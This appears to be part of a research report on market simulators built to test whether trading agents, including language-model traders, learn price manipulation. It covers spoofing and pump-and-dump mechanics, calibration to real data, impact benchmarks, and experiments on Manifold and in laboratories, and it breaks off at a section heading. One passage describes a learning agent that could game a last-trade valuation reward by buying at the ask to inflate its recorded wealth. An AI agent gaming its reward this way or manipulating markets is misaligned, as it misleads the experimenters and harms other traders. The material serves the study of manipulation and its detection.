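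Even an undisputed elasticity estimate would not fit an order book. If a company has a billion shares at 10 dollars each, an elasticity of 0.2 means that investors sell 20 million shares for each dollar of price rise, and an elasticity of 1 means 100 million. The small order book at the beginning of this report had 600 shares for sale within 3 cents of the midpoint, or about 20,000 per dollar. Suppose a manipulator's contract pays 50,000 dollars for each dollar of price rise. By the formula, the manipulator would make 62.50 dollars if $k$ is 20 million, and 62,500 dollars if it is 20,000. The larger profit isn't credible either, because it requires a price rise of 2.50 dollars, far beyond any offer in that book.

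The elasticities over seconds and over months differ so much because they measure the responses of different traders. Pension funds, index funds and private investors can all respond to a price over several months, but over a few seconds the only sellers are those who already have orders waiting and those whose programs react at once. Their reasons for selling differ too. A market maker that expects the price to fall back within a minute may sell a great deal after a rise too small for a pension fund to notice. So there is no simple rule, such as multiplying by a fixed fraction, for converting one elasticity into the other.

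The relevant period is how long the manipulator has to hold the price. If a contract pays out on the average of the last five minutes of trading, the cost of manipulation depends on how many shares other traders would sell during those five minutes. If it pays out on a monthly average, slower investors have time to respond, so a simulator with only fast traders will underestimate that cost.

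## Choosing the sequence of fundamental values

The number of shares other traders sell as a price rises also depends on what they expect the asset to be worth later. In most simulators, some traders form that expectation by observing the fundamental value. The builder's choice of how this value moves therefore partly determines how strongly the market resists a manipulator.

### What the simulator uses the value for

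Fundamental value has up to three uses. Traders base their orders on it, the simulator uses it to value whatever they still hold at the end, and the experimenter compares it with the price to measure distortion. The model of Wang and colleagues uses one sequence for all three.

*Limited or Biased* (Liu, Dwarakanath and colleagues, 2024) trains agents to trade like people with various psychological biases. Its value traders observe the fundamental value, and it measures market efficiency by the relative gap between that value and the traded price. But the learning agent's reward counts each share it holds at the latest trade price rather than the fundamental value.

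A reward of this kind can itself encourage manipulation. Suppose the last trade took place at the best bid of 10.00, and the best ask is 10.02. An agent that owns 100 shares and buys two more at 10.02 raises its recorded wealth by 2 dollars, and if this is the last trade of the day, it keeps the reward. The agent of Liu and colleagues could only bid below the midpoint and offer above it, which largely rules this out, but an agent that can accept the best offer might well learn to do it. If the simulator values final holdings at the fundamental value, the agent gains nothing by doing this.

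### How traders estimate the final value

In the model of Wang and colleagues, fundamental value reverts to its long-run mean $\bar r$ at a rate of $\kappa$ per step. A trader who arrives at step $t$ needs to know what the asset will be worth at the final step $T$. It takes its previous estimate, moves it towards the mean to allow for the time since its last visit, and averages it with its new observation, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. If the old estimate is now 10.10, the observation is 10.40 and both are equally uncertain, its estimate of today's value is 10.25. Call this estimate $\tilde r_t$. The estimate of the final value is then

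$$\hat r_t = \left(1-(1-\kappa)^{T-t}\right)\bar r + (1-\kappa)^{T-t}\,\tilde r_t .$$

The weight on today's value depends on the reversion rate and on how much time is left:

| Reversion rate $\kappa$ | 10 steps left | 100 steps left | 1,000 steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.006 | almost 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0 (random walk) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the long-run mean is 10.00, 100 steps are left, and a manipulator has pushed the price to 10.40. One trader estimates today's value at 9.80 and another at 10.60. At a reversion rate of 0.05, both expect a final value within half a cent of 10.00, so both want to sell despite disagreeing about today's value. At a rate of 0.001, they expect 9.82 and 10.54. The first still sells, but the second buys, which helps the manipulator hold the price up.

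This changes $k$, the number of units the manipulator has to absorb for each dollar of price rise. The earlier formula for $k$ included only the spread $\sigma$ of private values. If traders' estimates of today's value also differ, with a standard deviation of $s$, then $\sqrt{\sigma^2 + w^2 s^2}$ replaces $\sigma$, where $w$ is the weight from the table. With $\sigma = 0.10$ and $s = 0.30$, lowering the reversion rate from 0.05 to 0.001 cuts $k$ to about 35% of its former value. The maximum profit from moving a benchmark, $H^2/(2k)$, nearly triples, even though the traders' private values and the manipulator's contract are unchanged.

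The reversion rate also limits spoofing. A heuristic belief learning trader never bids above its own valuation of the asset, because it would expect a loss if the bid succeeded, so a spoof order can at most make it give up its profit margin. When reversion is strong, these valuations stay close to the mean, apart from differences due to private values. Momentum traders don't estimate the asset's value, so reversion doesn't restrain them directly.

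Because the weight depends on the time left, the same market can be easier to manipulate late in a run than early. In a run of 10,000 steps with a rate of 0.001, the current value has almost no weight at step 1,000 and a weight of 0.90 at step 9,900. A builder who shortens the time step also has to lower the rate and reduce the shocks. For example, if the step shrinks from one second to a tenth of a second, a rate of 0.05 should fall to about 0.0051 and the shocks to about a third of their size.

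Wang and colleagues assume that every background trader knows the long-run mean of the fundamental value, its reversion rate and the size of its shocks. These traders can all anchor their estimates to correct figures that nobody has for a real share. The simulator may therefore understate how far a manipulator can move the price, at least when reversion is strong.

### Other sequences

| Sequence | Best forecast of the final value | Main difficulty in a manipulation test |
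|---|---|---|
| Constant | The constant | Traders have nothing to learn from prices |
| Random walk | Today's value | Large shocks hide the agent's effect |
| Mean-reverting | Between today's value and the mean | An agent can profit from reversion alone |
| Jumping | Depends on what traders know about the jumps | An agent can learn fixed jump times |
| Derived from recorded prices | Depends on the recorded day | Past distortions become part of the value |

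A fundamental value that follows a random walk does not tend to return to a fixed level. This is closer to how share prices behave over short periods, but the value can end up far from where it started, so results vary much more from run to run.

*Classifying and Clustering Trading Agents* (Wilinski, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses a value that jumps from 100 to 70 after five hours of trading, stays there for the next five, then returns to 100 and drops to 70 again. Only 40 of the 1,590 traders observe it, because the researchers did not want it to dominate the price. That is reasonable for their purpose, but in a manipulation test it would leave very few traders with a reason to oppose a distorted price. Before any manipulator enters the market, the builder can use a jump to help measure this resistance by timing how long the price takes to reach the new value.

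The study tested whether machine learning can recognize types of traders from their behaviour. With nine standard measures of trading activity, one common classifier identified none of the traders who observe the value, mistaking them for trend traders or random traders. With nine more measures, including profits in the period after each jump, it correctly identified between 31% and 82% of them, depending on the subtype. A manipulation detector faces much the same problem. Someone who sells heavily while the price falls may be pushing it down or may know that the value has dropped, and it may not be possible to tell which from the orders alone.

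### Values extracted from recorded prices

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered almost as fast, in what became known as the Flash Crash. Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues (2024), in *High-Frequency Financial Market Simulation and Flash Crash Scenarios Analysis*, a project led from Imperial College London, simulated the market for futures on the S&P 500 index, where the crash began. Their fundamental traders buy or sell according to

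$$a(V_t - P_t) + b(V_t - P_t)^3,$$

where $V_t$ is fundamental value and $P_t$ the price, so they respond more than twice as strongly when the gap doubles.

The researchers needed a fundamental value for every tenth of a second. Economists usually define fundamental value as the discounted sum of future dividends, but calculating it this way requires strong assumptions and can't show how the value changes within a day. The researchers therefore used a Kalman smoother, a statistical method that treats each observed price as a hidden value plus noise and estimates the hidden value from the prices before and after it. They applied it to each day's recorded prices and fed the resulting sequence into the simulation.

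The method is practical, and it produces changes in value at realistic times. But it is circular to use prices to estimate the value and then use that value to judge whether prices are distorted. The simplest Kalman smoother assumes that the value follows a random walk. It estimates the value at each minute as a weighted average of prices, with weights that shrink by a fixed fraction, say 20%, for each minute before or after. If someone pushes the price up by 50 cents for one minute, the estimated value for that minute rises by about 6 cents, so 44 cents of the push still count as distortion. If the push lasts 21 minutes, the estimate rises by about 45 cents in the middle, and only 5 cents count as distortion. The longer a manipulator moved the price in the real market, the more of that move is included in the fundamental value, and simulated value traders will then trade to keep the price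 near the manipulated level.

A second problem is that the smoother uses later prices as well as earlier ones, so the fundamental traders' orders at 10:00 partly reflect where the real price went after 10:00. A learning agent that follows those orders can profit from this foresight without manipulating anything. Using only earlier prices would prevent the foresight but not the circularity. To avoid the circularity, a builder could estimate the value from a related market that the suspected manipulation did not reach, or measure distortion against a paired run instead of against the value.

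The circularity matters less when comparing simulations that use the same sequence of fundamental values. In the Flash Crash simulations of Gao and colleagues, the crash was smaller when fundamental traders traded more often. How often they traded had no obvious effect on mini flash crashes, which are much shorter. Knowing the fundamental value helps stabilize a price only if traders act on it before the disturbance ends.

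### Profit from reversion

An agent in a mean-reverting market can make money by buying below the mean and selling above it. If the agent also places and cancels many orders, an experimenter may mistake this profit for the proceeds of manipulation.

Chakraborty and Kearns (2011), in *Market Making and Mean Reversion*, studied how a simple market maker's profit depends on the path of the price. They found a trade-off between small fluctuations, which earn it money, and net price changes, which cost it money. The trade-off is easy to see for a market maker that sells one share whenever the price rises by a cent and buys one whenever it falls by a cent. If $K$ is the total number of one-cent moves in either direction and $z$ is the net change in cents, its profit in cents is

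$$\frac{K - z^2}{2}.$$

The market maker makes 50 cents after 50 rises and 50 falls, but loses 150 cents after 60 rises and 40 falls because it keeps selling shares as the price rises. On a random walk, these gains and losses cancel out on average. When the price keeps returning to a mean, $z$ stays small while $K$ continues to grow, so the market maker earns a steady profit without moving the price. Chakraborty and Kearns proved that market making is generally profitable on mean-reverting prices. For one standard mean-reverting process, they showed that it is still profitable on average with some limits on how often the market maker can trade.

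Such a strategy can look a lot like spoofing because the market maker has orders on both sides of the book and replaces them as the price moves. *Limit order trading with a mean reverting reference price* also shows that, far from the end of trading, the optimal prices for a trader's buy and sell orders stay constant as the market moves. If the mean is 10.00 and the price is 10.30, an honest buy order might therefore wait at 9.95, far below the best bid, where a detector might well flag it.

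Running the agent on a random walk as a control removes the profit from mean reversion, but it also makes manipulation easier, because traders who no longer expect the price to return to a mean resist it less. If the agent's profit disappears anyway, it probably came from reversion. If some profit remains, the control doesn't show how much of the original profit came from reversion and how much from manipulation.

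### Learning one day by heart

If every training run uses the same sequence of fundamental values, an agent can learn the sequence instead of learning how to trade. In one of Liu and colleagues' test markets, the fundamental value follows a single sine wave, rising and falling back in the first half of the day, then dipping and recovering in the second. They show that the best strategy is simply to sell in the first half and buy in the second. An agent trained only on that day could follow this strategy using only the time.

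An agent that has memorised the sequence of fundamental values can look as if it is running a pump-and-dump. If it can see the time and has trained many times on the jumping sequence of Wilinski and colleagues, it will learn to buy shortly before the value rises from 70 to 100 and sell afterwards. The records will then contain heavy purchases, followed by a steep price rise and sales at the top. But a paired run without the agent would show that the price rises anyway.

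Testing the agent on new sequences shows whether it learned anything general. If its profit falls, the strategy depended on the old sequence, but it could still have been manipulative. Mizuta's agent, for example, manipulated prices with a list of trades that fitted only one market. An experimenter therefore also needs the paired run to find out whether the agent moved the price. Testing on new sequences is harder with historical data, because each recorded day supplies only one sequence.

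New sequences can also reveal habits that an agent acquired in training. Liu and colleagues trained two agents in a mean-reverting market, one that valued future rewards almost as much as immediate ones and one that cared mostly about the next minute. They then tested both on a day when a temporary 1% drop interrupted a steady rise. During the drop, the short-sighted agent placed 0.41 buy orders for each sell order, while the patient one placed 0.94 and increased its holdings. The researchers attribute the difference to foresight, which is plausible because both agents had trained in the same kind of market. But the patient agent had also learned in a market where prices tend to recover. If it had trained on a random walk, it might have been less willing to hold on, which would have made it easier to exploit for a manipulator who pushes prices down to buy cheaply.

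### Shocks that hide the agent's effect

A reinforcement learning agent receives only its total reward, which includes changes in the value of its shares. Suppose it holds 100 shares for 100 steps, and its manipulation earns one dollar on average. If the value of a share follows a random walk with shocks of about one cent per step, the value of the agent's holdings varies by about 10 dollars from run to run. It would take about 400 runs for the average profit to be two standard errors above zero. If the share value instead starts at its mean and reverts to it at a rate of 0.05, with the same shocks, the holdings vary by only 3.20 dollars, and 41 runs are enough.

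The manipulation is equally profitable in both cases but much easier to learn in the second. An agent that fails to manipulate a volatile market may therefore have lacked training rather than opportunity. Tsaknaki and colleagues' results at high volatility are ambiguous for a similar reason.

An experimenter can remove most of this noise with paired runs, provided the random draws match. *ABIDES* (Byrd, Hybinette and Balch, 2019) describes a simulator that ensures this for the traders by using one starting number to create a separate stream of random numbers for each agent. If all traders shared one stream, a single extra draw by the manipulator would change everyone else's later draws, and the two runs would differ for reasons unrelated to manipulation. The value sequence needs the same protection, and the simplest way to provide it is to generate the whole sequence before trading begins.

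Rewarding the agent with the difference between two paired runs would speed up learning, but it would also give the agent information that no real trader has. The experiment would then no longer show that profit alone can lead an agent to manipulation.

### Language models that know the value

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, used the simplest sequence, a constant value of 14 per share in all 20 trading periods. The expected dividend of 0.70 divided by the 5% interest rate equals 14, and the experiment paid 14 for each share at the end. They told every language-model trader in its prompt that the value is exactly 14 at all times. The study covered fourteen models, and in most markets 20 copies of one model traded with each other.

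Prices still rose above 14 on average in the early periods and then fell back. The typical gap between price and value varied widely by model. It was about 0.03 in DeepSeek V3's markets, about 0.2 in those of Llama 3.3, and more than 10 in those of GPT-4o mini and the older Llama 3.1. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o the gaps were about 4 and 5, but Henning and colleagues found gaps below 1 for the same two models in a very similar experiment. The two studies differ in details such as the number of periods and the wording of the prompts, so a constant and known value evidently doesn't guarantee a stable baseline.

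The traders also forecast prices. After a rise of 10% in the latest period, their forecasts of the price change over the next ten periods were about 4 to 6 percentage points higher, depending on the statistical controls. Ouyang and Sui interpret this as the human habit of expecting trends to continue. That expectation may be correct, because in a market full of trend followers a rising price may well keep rising for a while. Either way, the forecasts suggest that a manipulator who starts a price rise could attract followers even when everyone knows the fundamental value.

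Instructions also made a large difference. Telling all traders to follow trends more strongly raised what appears to be the average price from 17.0 to 22.3, and telling them to concentrate on fundamentals lowered it to 15.4. The paper's text describes these figures as scores for the traders' reasoning, but those scores only run from 0 to 1, so the figures are more likely average prices.

A constant value makes distortion easy to measure, because every price other than 14 is wrong. But it also removes a main reason why sensible traders fall for manipulation. In a real market, a sudden rise may mean that someone has good news, and a trader who ignores the rise may lose money. Here there is never any news, so a competent model can ignore price movements and refuse to pay more than 14. DeepSeek V3's near-perfect prices are therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a pump-and-dump in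 a share of uncertain value.

Ouyang and Sui acknowledge that they did not test changing values or continuous trading. Their market also has no manipulator and, like that of Henning and colleagues, rules out spoofing because it matches all orders once per period. A useful next experiment would give each model a noisy estimate of a changing value and add a scripted buyer who sometimes has real information and sometimes only pretends to. The models would then have to make the judgement that manipulators try to exploit, which is whether a price rise reflects real information.

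## Comparing the simulator with real markets

A market simulator depends on many numbers nobody has measured, such as how many momentum traders there are and how quickly they react. Recorded trading can help narrow these down. But most comparisons with real data check whether the simulated market looks realistic when left alone, while a manipulation test depends on how the market responds when someone interferes.

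### Stylized facts

A stylized fact is a statistical regularity that researchers have found in many real markets. Vyetrenko, Byrd and colleagues (2019), in *Get Real*, collected the main ones for order books, with formulas. Those about prices use the return, which is the change in the logarithm of the midpoint $m$ over an interval $\Delta$:

$$r_{t,\Delta} = \ln m_{t+\Delta} - \ln m_t.$$

For small changes, this is almost the same as the percentage change, so a rise from 10.00 to 10.01 is a return of about 0.1%.

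| Stylized fact | What to calculate | Usual result in real markets |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable returns | Correlation between earlier and later returns | Near zero beyond about 20 minutes |
| Heavy tails | Kurtosis, which rises with the share of extreme returns | High over short intervals, lower over long ones |
| Volatility clustering | Correlation between squared returns at different times | Positive for several days |
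| Long memory | Correlation between absolute returns a time $\tau$ apart | Shrinks as $\tau^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ between 0.2 and 0.4 |
| Gain/loss asymmetry | Skewness of returns | Shares fall faster than they rise |
| Volume and volatility | Regression of traded volume on volatility | Positive slope |
| Order sizes | Exponent of a power law | About 2 for limit orders, 2.3 to 2.7 for orders that trade at once |
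| Order lifetimes | Exponent of a power law | 1.3 to 1.6 |
| Daily pattern | Volume in each part of the day | High at the open and the close |

An exponent of 2 means that orders of 200 shares are about a quarter as common as orders of 100.

To measure price impact, researchers usually divide the day into short intervals and calculate the imbalance between buying and selling in each. If buy orders add up to 600 shares and sell orders to 400, the imbalance is 200 out of 1,000, or 0.2. They then group intervals with similar imbalances, average the price change in each group, and fit a curve of the form $\alpha P^{\beta}$, where $P$ is the imbalance. A $\beta$ below 1 means the curve is concave. But the curve combines the effect of the orders with the effect of any news that prompted them.

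### Five configurations of one simulator

In an expanded version published in 2020, Vyetrenko and colleagues compared five configurations with real data. The simplest trader mix had 5,000 noise traders, who each send one random order a day, and 100 value traders. A more diverse mix added a market maker and 25 momentum traders. Each mix was used in two configurations, one with a random, mean-reverting fundamental value and one with a recorded price series in that role. The fifth configuration was market replay. They compared returns with one-minute price changes of 30 randomly chosen American shares on each trading day of 2011, and order flow with a month of IBM orders.

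| Statistic | Interactive configuration closest to real data |
|---|---|
| Heavy tails | Simple mix, historical value |
| Unpredictable returns | Simple mix, historical value |
| Volatility clustering | Diverse mix, random value |
| Volume and volatility | None came close |
| Daily volume pattern | All four matched well |
| Time between orders | None came close |

Vyetrenko and colleagues conclude that a diverse mix of traders and a historical fundamental value make the simulation more realistic, although no configuration was best on every measure. Some of the similarities to real markets result directly from the simulator's inputs. The noise traders' arrival times come from a distribution with peaks at the open and the close, so a realistic daily volume pattern was guaranteed. Similarly, when value traders trade towards a recorded price, the simulated returns inherit some of the heavy tails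 in that price's returns. Neither similarity shows much about how the traders would respond to a manipulator.

The researchers did test one kind of response by adding an agent that traded 1%, 10% or 50% of the volume since its last order, every minute for half an hour. In the diverse mix with a historical fundamental value, the price shift grew with the agent's share of trading and lasted beyond the half hour, so that value doesn't tie the simulated price to its recorded path. In the replay, the price difference instead spiked as the recorded orders came in.

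For this experiment, the researchers reduced the value traders' arrival rate by a factor of about 1.4 to make price impact more realistic. This change would help a manipulator, because value traders are the ones who trade against a distorted price. Matching the stylized facts had evidently not determined how often value traders should arrive.

### Calibration

Calibration is the search for parameters that bring the simulated statistics as close as possible to the real ones. Usually the builder minimises a distance such as

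$$D(\theta) = \sum_j w_j \left(s_j(\theta) - s_j^{\text{real}}\right)^2,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the simulator's parameters, $s_j(\theta)$ is a simulated statistic, such as the kurtosis of returns, and $w_j$ is its weight. A computer tries a set of parameters, simulates many days, calculates the distance, and moves on to a set that looks more promising. The weights matter because the statistics have different scales. An error of 1 in a kurtosis of 12 is modest, while an error of 1 in a correlation is enormous. Two builders with the same data but different weights can therefore end up with different traders.

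Stillman, Baggott and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Calibration of Market Simulations using Neural Density Estimators and Embedding Networks*, avoided choosing statistics and weights by hand. They ran 10,000 simulations with parameters drawn at random from a plausible range. A neural network called an embedding network compressed the prices and volumes of each simulation into a short list of numbers. A second network learned which parameters were likely to have produced each list. Given a recorded day, the second network returns a probability for every combination of parameters instead of a single best fit.

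The researchers applied this method to one day of trading in a Hong Kong futures contract, using one model with only zero-intelligence traders and another with value, momentum and noise traders. In the second model, the day's data narrowed down the parameters of the value and noise traders, but most of the momentum traders' parameters could still lie almost anywhere in the allowed range. In the zero-intelligence model, the rate of orders that trade immediately had two separate likely values.

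In a pump-and-dump test, uncertainty about the momentum traders matters most. In the earlier example, the manipulator's profit rose from 50 to 500 dollars when momentum traders bought 990 units instead of 900 for each dollar of price rise. Using only the best-fitting value hides this uncertainty, so a builder can keep the whole distribution of parameter values and run the test on many sets drawn from it.

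The two models also reproduced much the same stylized facts on that day, despite their different traders, but they differed in price impact. Stillman and colleagues report a coefficient for the impact curve of 0.07 in the recorded data, 0.01 in the model with three types of trader, and −0.25 in the zero-intelligence model.

### Markets that look the same until someone interferes

More data would not necessarily solve this problem, because two markets can produce exactly the same price statistics for different reasons. Suppose that each minute's return is 30% of the previous minute's return plus a random shock:

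$$r_t = 0.3\, r_{t-1} + e_t.$$

In the first market, the shock is news, and the 30% comes from momentum traders who buy after a rise. In the second, no one trades on price moves, but news reaches traders in instalments, each about 30% as large as the last. Both markets have the same volatility, tails and correlations at every interval. After 20 minutes the correlation is almost zero, so both pass the test for unpredictable returns.

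Suppose a manipulator now buys enough in each market to raise the price by 10 cents, and that this rise would last if nobody reacted. In the second market, the price stays 10 cents higher. In the first, momentum traders add 3 cents, then 0.9, then 0.27, and so on, until the total rise is about 14.3 cents. Nobody could have predicted this difference from statistics calculated on undisturbed prices. Knowing which orders came from momentum traders would help, but public order data are anonymous.

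Spoofing raises the same difficulty with waiting orders. Suppose that in recorded data, the price rises by 2 cents on average in the minute after the book shows 2,000 more shares wanted than offered. Traders may have read the book and bought because of it. Good news may have led some people to place waiting orders and others to buy at once. There may also have been few shares for sale, so that ordinary purchases moved the price further. A spoof order works only through traders who read the book. A fake order for 2,000 shares would raise the price by about 2 cents if those traders caused the whole rise, but would do nothing if news caused it.

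A builder who gives imbalance traders just enough influence to reproduce the 2 cents assumes that traders reading the order book cause all of it, which will usually make spoofing look too profitable. The opposite error can occur if the data already contain many spoof orders after which the price fell back, because the correlation will then understate how strongly traders react at first.

Measuring how the market reacts to an order requires orders whose timing is unrelated to news, and ideally random. Researchers can't place random orders on an exchange and then cancel them, since that might itself be spoofing. But a broker with a genuine order to fill could randomise the minute in which it adds the order to the book, and compare what happens next with what happens after minutes in which it waited. This would measure the market's response to the order rather than a coincidence, but only for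 orders of ordinary size.

For a manipulation test, the most important comparison is how prices and other traders respond to the same added order in the simulator and in a real market. The stylized facts can help reject a bad simulator, but reproducing them doesn't show that a simulator is good, because a market replay reproduces all of them perfectly even though its traders don't respond to the added order.

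### What generative models do with an added order

*LOB-Bench* (Nagy, Frey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a standard way to score generative models. It compares generated with real data on spreads, volumes, imbalances and the time between orders, and also trains a separate network to tell the two apart. Models that generate one message at a time did better than older types. *Painting the market* (2025) later claimed the best results on this benchmark with a diffusion model, a technique better known for generating images. The model still had trouble generalising and modelling shares whose minimum price step is relatively large.

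These scores mostly describe undisturbed markets. In *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026) instead added large orders to markets generated by five neural models and eight simpler ones, for five American shares. Each large order consisted of 100 small purchases or sales, spaced so that they made up about 10% of the orders that execute immediately. To remove any price drift that would have happened anyway, the researchers subtracted the average price path after sales from the average path after purchases and halved the result.

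Each experiment was run a second time with the orders hidden from the model, to separate the model's reaction from the orders' direct impact. The orders still traded, but the model generated its next messages as if they didn't exist. For every neural model and every share, the peak impact was at least three times as large when the model could see the orders.

In real markets, the exponent of the impact curve is about 0.5, the square root discussed earlier. After the last trade, the impact falls to about two thirds of its peak and eventually to about half. For shares of the chip maker AMD, the neural models gave these results:

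| Model | Exponent | Size of impact (real markets: about 0.5) | Impact left after a pause, relative to its level when trading stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| S5-120M | 0.66 | 2.2 | 1.19 |
| S5-4k | 0.79 | 4.0 | 1.15 |
| Mamba3 | 0.87 | 7.7 | 1.16 |
| Mamba3-4k | 0.93 | 8.4 | 1.36 |
| GDN | 0.90 | 8.6 | 0.88 |

The impact was 4 to 17 times too large, and in four of the five models the price kept moving in the same direction after trading stopped. GDN's price fell back somewhat, but Nigmatulin and colleagues don't count this as recovery because it also drifted down a long way when nobody added orders. The impact was 12 to 50 times too large for the one share not in the training data.

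An agent trained in a model like Mamba3-4k could well learn a pump-and-dump that would lose money in a real market, as a rough calculation illustrates. Suppose a trader's purchases raise the price by 10 cents, she waits, and her sales then lower it by 10 cents along the same kind of curve. With a square-root curve and a price increase that shrinks to two thirds of its peak while she waits, she buys at an average of 6.7 cents above the starting price and sells at about the starting price, losing 6.7 cents a share. With the figures for Mamba3-4k, she buys at an average of 5.2 cents above the starting price and sells at 8.4 cents above it, gaining about 3 cents a share. The calculation ignores the bid-ask spread, and the researchers measured the price change during the pause after a shorter series of trades than the one they used to estimate the exponent.

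Models that scored better on *LOB-Bench* did not reliably produce more realistic impact curves. On Microsoft shares, models with more realistic order statistics tended to have less realistic exponents, while on Google shares the relation was weakly positive. Nigmatulin and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the models' short memory. Most of the models were trained on 500 messages at a time, but the AMD experiment ran for about 40,000, so the price before the purchases had dropped out of their memory well before the end. The two models with a memory of 4,000 messages did no better, but even that is far too short to settle the question.

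In the benchmark, the number of trading days mattered more than the number of simulations. With fewer than five days, the estimates often looked precise but were wrong. All the added orders traded immediately, so the benchmark doesn't show how these models respond to a large waiting order, which one would need to know to test for spoofing.

### Pushing prices in 817 prediction markets

*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports an experiment that measured the effect of trades in real markets, as a paired run does in a simulator. In a prediction market, people buy shares that pay out if some event happens, so the price can serve as an estimate of the event's probability. The researchers randomly assigned 817 markets on the platform Manifold to three groups. They bought "yes" shares in the first group until each market's price rose by 5 percentage points, bought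 "no" shares in the second until it fell by 5, and made no trades in the third. Because the assignment was random, later differences between the groups show the effect of the trades.

Right after the trades, the "yes" group was about 10 points above the "no" group. The gap was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Other traders had undone only a quarter of the push after a week and 44% after 60 days.

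Prices recovered faster in busier markets. Within a week, they recovered 33% of the push in markets with at least the median number of traders, and 17% in the others. The recovery was 47% where traders could compare the price with an estimate for the same question on the forecasting site Metaculus, and 23% where they could not, though the difference was only weakly significant. A follow-up in 110 markets with a currency that traders could exchange for dollars also found a lasting effect and a partial recovery over six days.

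The effect could have lasted even if the trades fooled no one. In the researchers' own simulation with eleven traders who never changed their beliefs, the price recovered by only about 40%. The traders disliked risk and had limited money, so they didn't bet enough to push it all the way back. A price can also stay distorted in the market that Balch and colleagues tested, where zero-intelligence traders learn nothing from the manipulator's order.

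Manipulation can lose money even when part of the price change lasts. Suppose a manipulator buys shares, moving the price from 50 to 55 and paying 52.5 on average. A week later the price is 53.75. If her sales push it down by 5, she receives 51.25 on average and loses 1.25 a share. The manipulation would be profitable only if she had another reason to want a higher price, such as a contract whose value depends on it.

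A builder can copy this design by pushing the price up in some simulated markets and down in others, then plotting how much of the gap remains over time. The percentages don't carry over to a stock exchange. Manifold uses a formula to set the price after each trade instead of an ordinary order book. The markets had 27 traders on average, and the researchers left out any that would have cost more than about two dollars' worth of play money to move. Results can differ greatly between settings. In an older experiment, Camerer placed large bets at racetracks and later cancelled them, and the effect on the odds seems to have vanished within about 20 minutes.

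### People and simulated people against the same robot

Laboratory markets allow a closer comparison, because the experimenter knows the true value of the share and can repeat the same manipulation in a simulator. In an experiment by Veiga and Vorsatz, people traded a share that was worth either 100 or 220, and three of the twelve traders in each group knew which. In some sessions, a robot bought ten shares at rising prices and then sold them. Fonseca i Casas and Montero Montero (2026), in *Conceptualization and experimentation of asset market with price manipulation*, rebuilt this market with simulated traders, who differed in experience, calmness, independence and analytical style. They report these average prices:

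| True value | Robot | People | Simulated traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 132 | 151 |
| 100 | Yes | 183 | 160 |
| 220 | No | 218 | 151 |
| 220 | Yes | 217 | 181 |

They conclude that their results agree with the human experiment, since the robot raised prices in the simulation too. It also lost money in both. But the price changes followed nearly the opposite pattern. In the human experiment, the robot raised the price by 51 when the share was worth 100 and had no effect when it was worth 220. In the simulation, it raised the price by about 8 when the share was worth 100 and by 30 when it was worth 220.

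The prices without the robot suggest why. In the market with people, the price was close to 220 when the share was worth 220, so it reflected what the informed traders knew. The share could never be worth more than that, which left the robot no room to raise the price. In the simulator, the price was 151 whatever the share was worth, so the informed traders had no visible effect on it and the robot had plenty of room to raise it. Checking only whether manipulation raises prices would have missed this difference.

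The human results were also not an independent test of the simulation. In an early version, the simulated traders gave too much weight to their hunches and the prices didn't match the human results, so Fonseca i Casas and Montero Montero changed the model. The final version contains no randomness, so it produces only one outcome per scenario. They also report that small changes to the traders' traits lead to completely different results, so a single outcome can't show whether an increase of 8 was caused by the robot or resulted from the particular settings.

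Laboratory experiments with people also differ from real markets. As Rasooly and Rozzi point out, most participants are students rather than professional traders, the information they receive is simple and abstract, and there are usually only a handful of markets. Human participants are still a useful check on simulated ones, including language models. In the comparison by Henning and colleagues, language models traded much closer to fundamental value than people did.

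### Spoofing in account records and in court

The most useful evidence on spoofing on a real exchange comes from the Korean account records mentioned earlier, in *Microstructure-based manipulation* (Lee, Eom and Park, 2013). About half of the spoof orders accompanied day trading, in which someone buys and sells the same share within a day. Lee and colleagues found that the spoofers made substantial extra profits and tended to target companies with low share prices and less transparent management.

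The exchange later changed what it disclosed about waiting orders, and the number of spoof orders fell sharply. This is closer to an experiment than a correlation is, because the change affected what traders could see. It also agrees with the simulations of Wang and colleagues, in which hiding the best price levels greatly reduced the spoofer's gain. Builders can test a simulator by changing its disclosure rule and checking whether spoofing becomes less profitable. However, some of the decline may have occurred because spoofers switched to orders that suited the new rule but fell outside the researchers' definition.

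Court cases cover fewer people in more detail. In 2015, an American jury convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia. His program placed small orders that he wanted to trade on one side of the order book, and large orders on the other side that it quickly cancelled. A simulator's builder can script an agent to reproduce the sequence, size and timing of the orders in such a case.

Prosecuted cases are a biased sample of manipulation. To be taken to court, a manipulator must attract attention, leave evidence of intent and do enough damage to justify a trial. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 spoofers make 50,000 dollars each, while the other 900 lose 1,000 dollars each because their orders trade by accident. The average profit is 4,100 dollars. If the authorities notice only the spoofers who succeed, everyone they prosecute will have made 50,000 dollars, about twelve times the average. A simulator calibrated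 to reproduce those profits would have background traders who are far too easy to fool.

Court records also leave out manipulators skilled enough to avoid detection, and they contain few honest traders whose orders looked like manipulation. A detector trained on these records will therefore be best at recognising the kind of spoofing that regulators already catch, and its error rate on ordinary trading will be unknown.

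## Testing whether the finding survives changes to the market

Comparing simulated markets with real market data usually leaves more than one that is plausible. A researcher who finds manipulation in one therefore has to check whether it also occurs in the others. The steps below support different claims, and the later ones usually require far more resources.

| Step | What it can establish |
|---|---|
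| 1. Fix the claim and the measure | Which results would count against the claim |
| 2. List plausible ranges for the market's settings | Which markets the claim covers |
| 3. Use paired runs | That one chosen change caused the difference in the simulation |
| 4. Include an arm without manipulation | How much of the profit comes from manipulation |
| 5. Test frozen and retrained agents | Whether a strategy survives a change, and whether agents can learn a new one |
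| 6. Let the background traders adapt | Whether manipulation depends on traders who keep losing |
| 7. Repeat in a second simulator | Whether the finding depends on one program |
| 8. Report where the finding fails | Where the claim stops being true |

### The claim and the ranges

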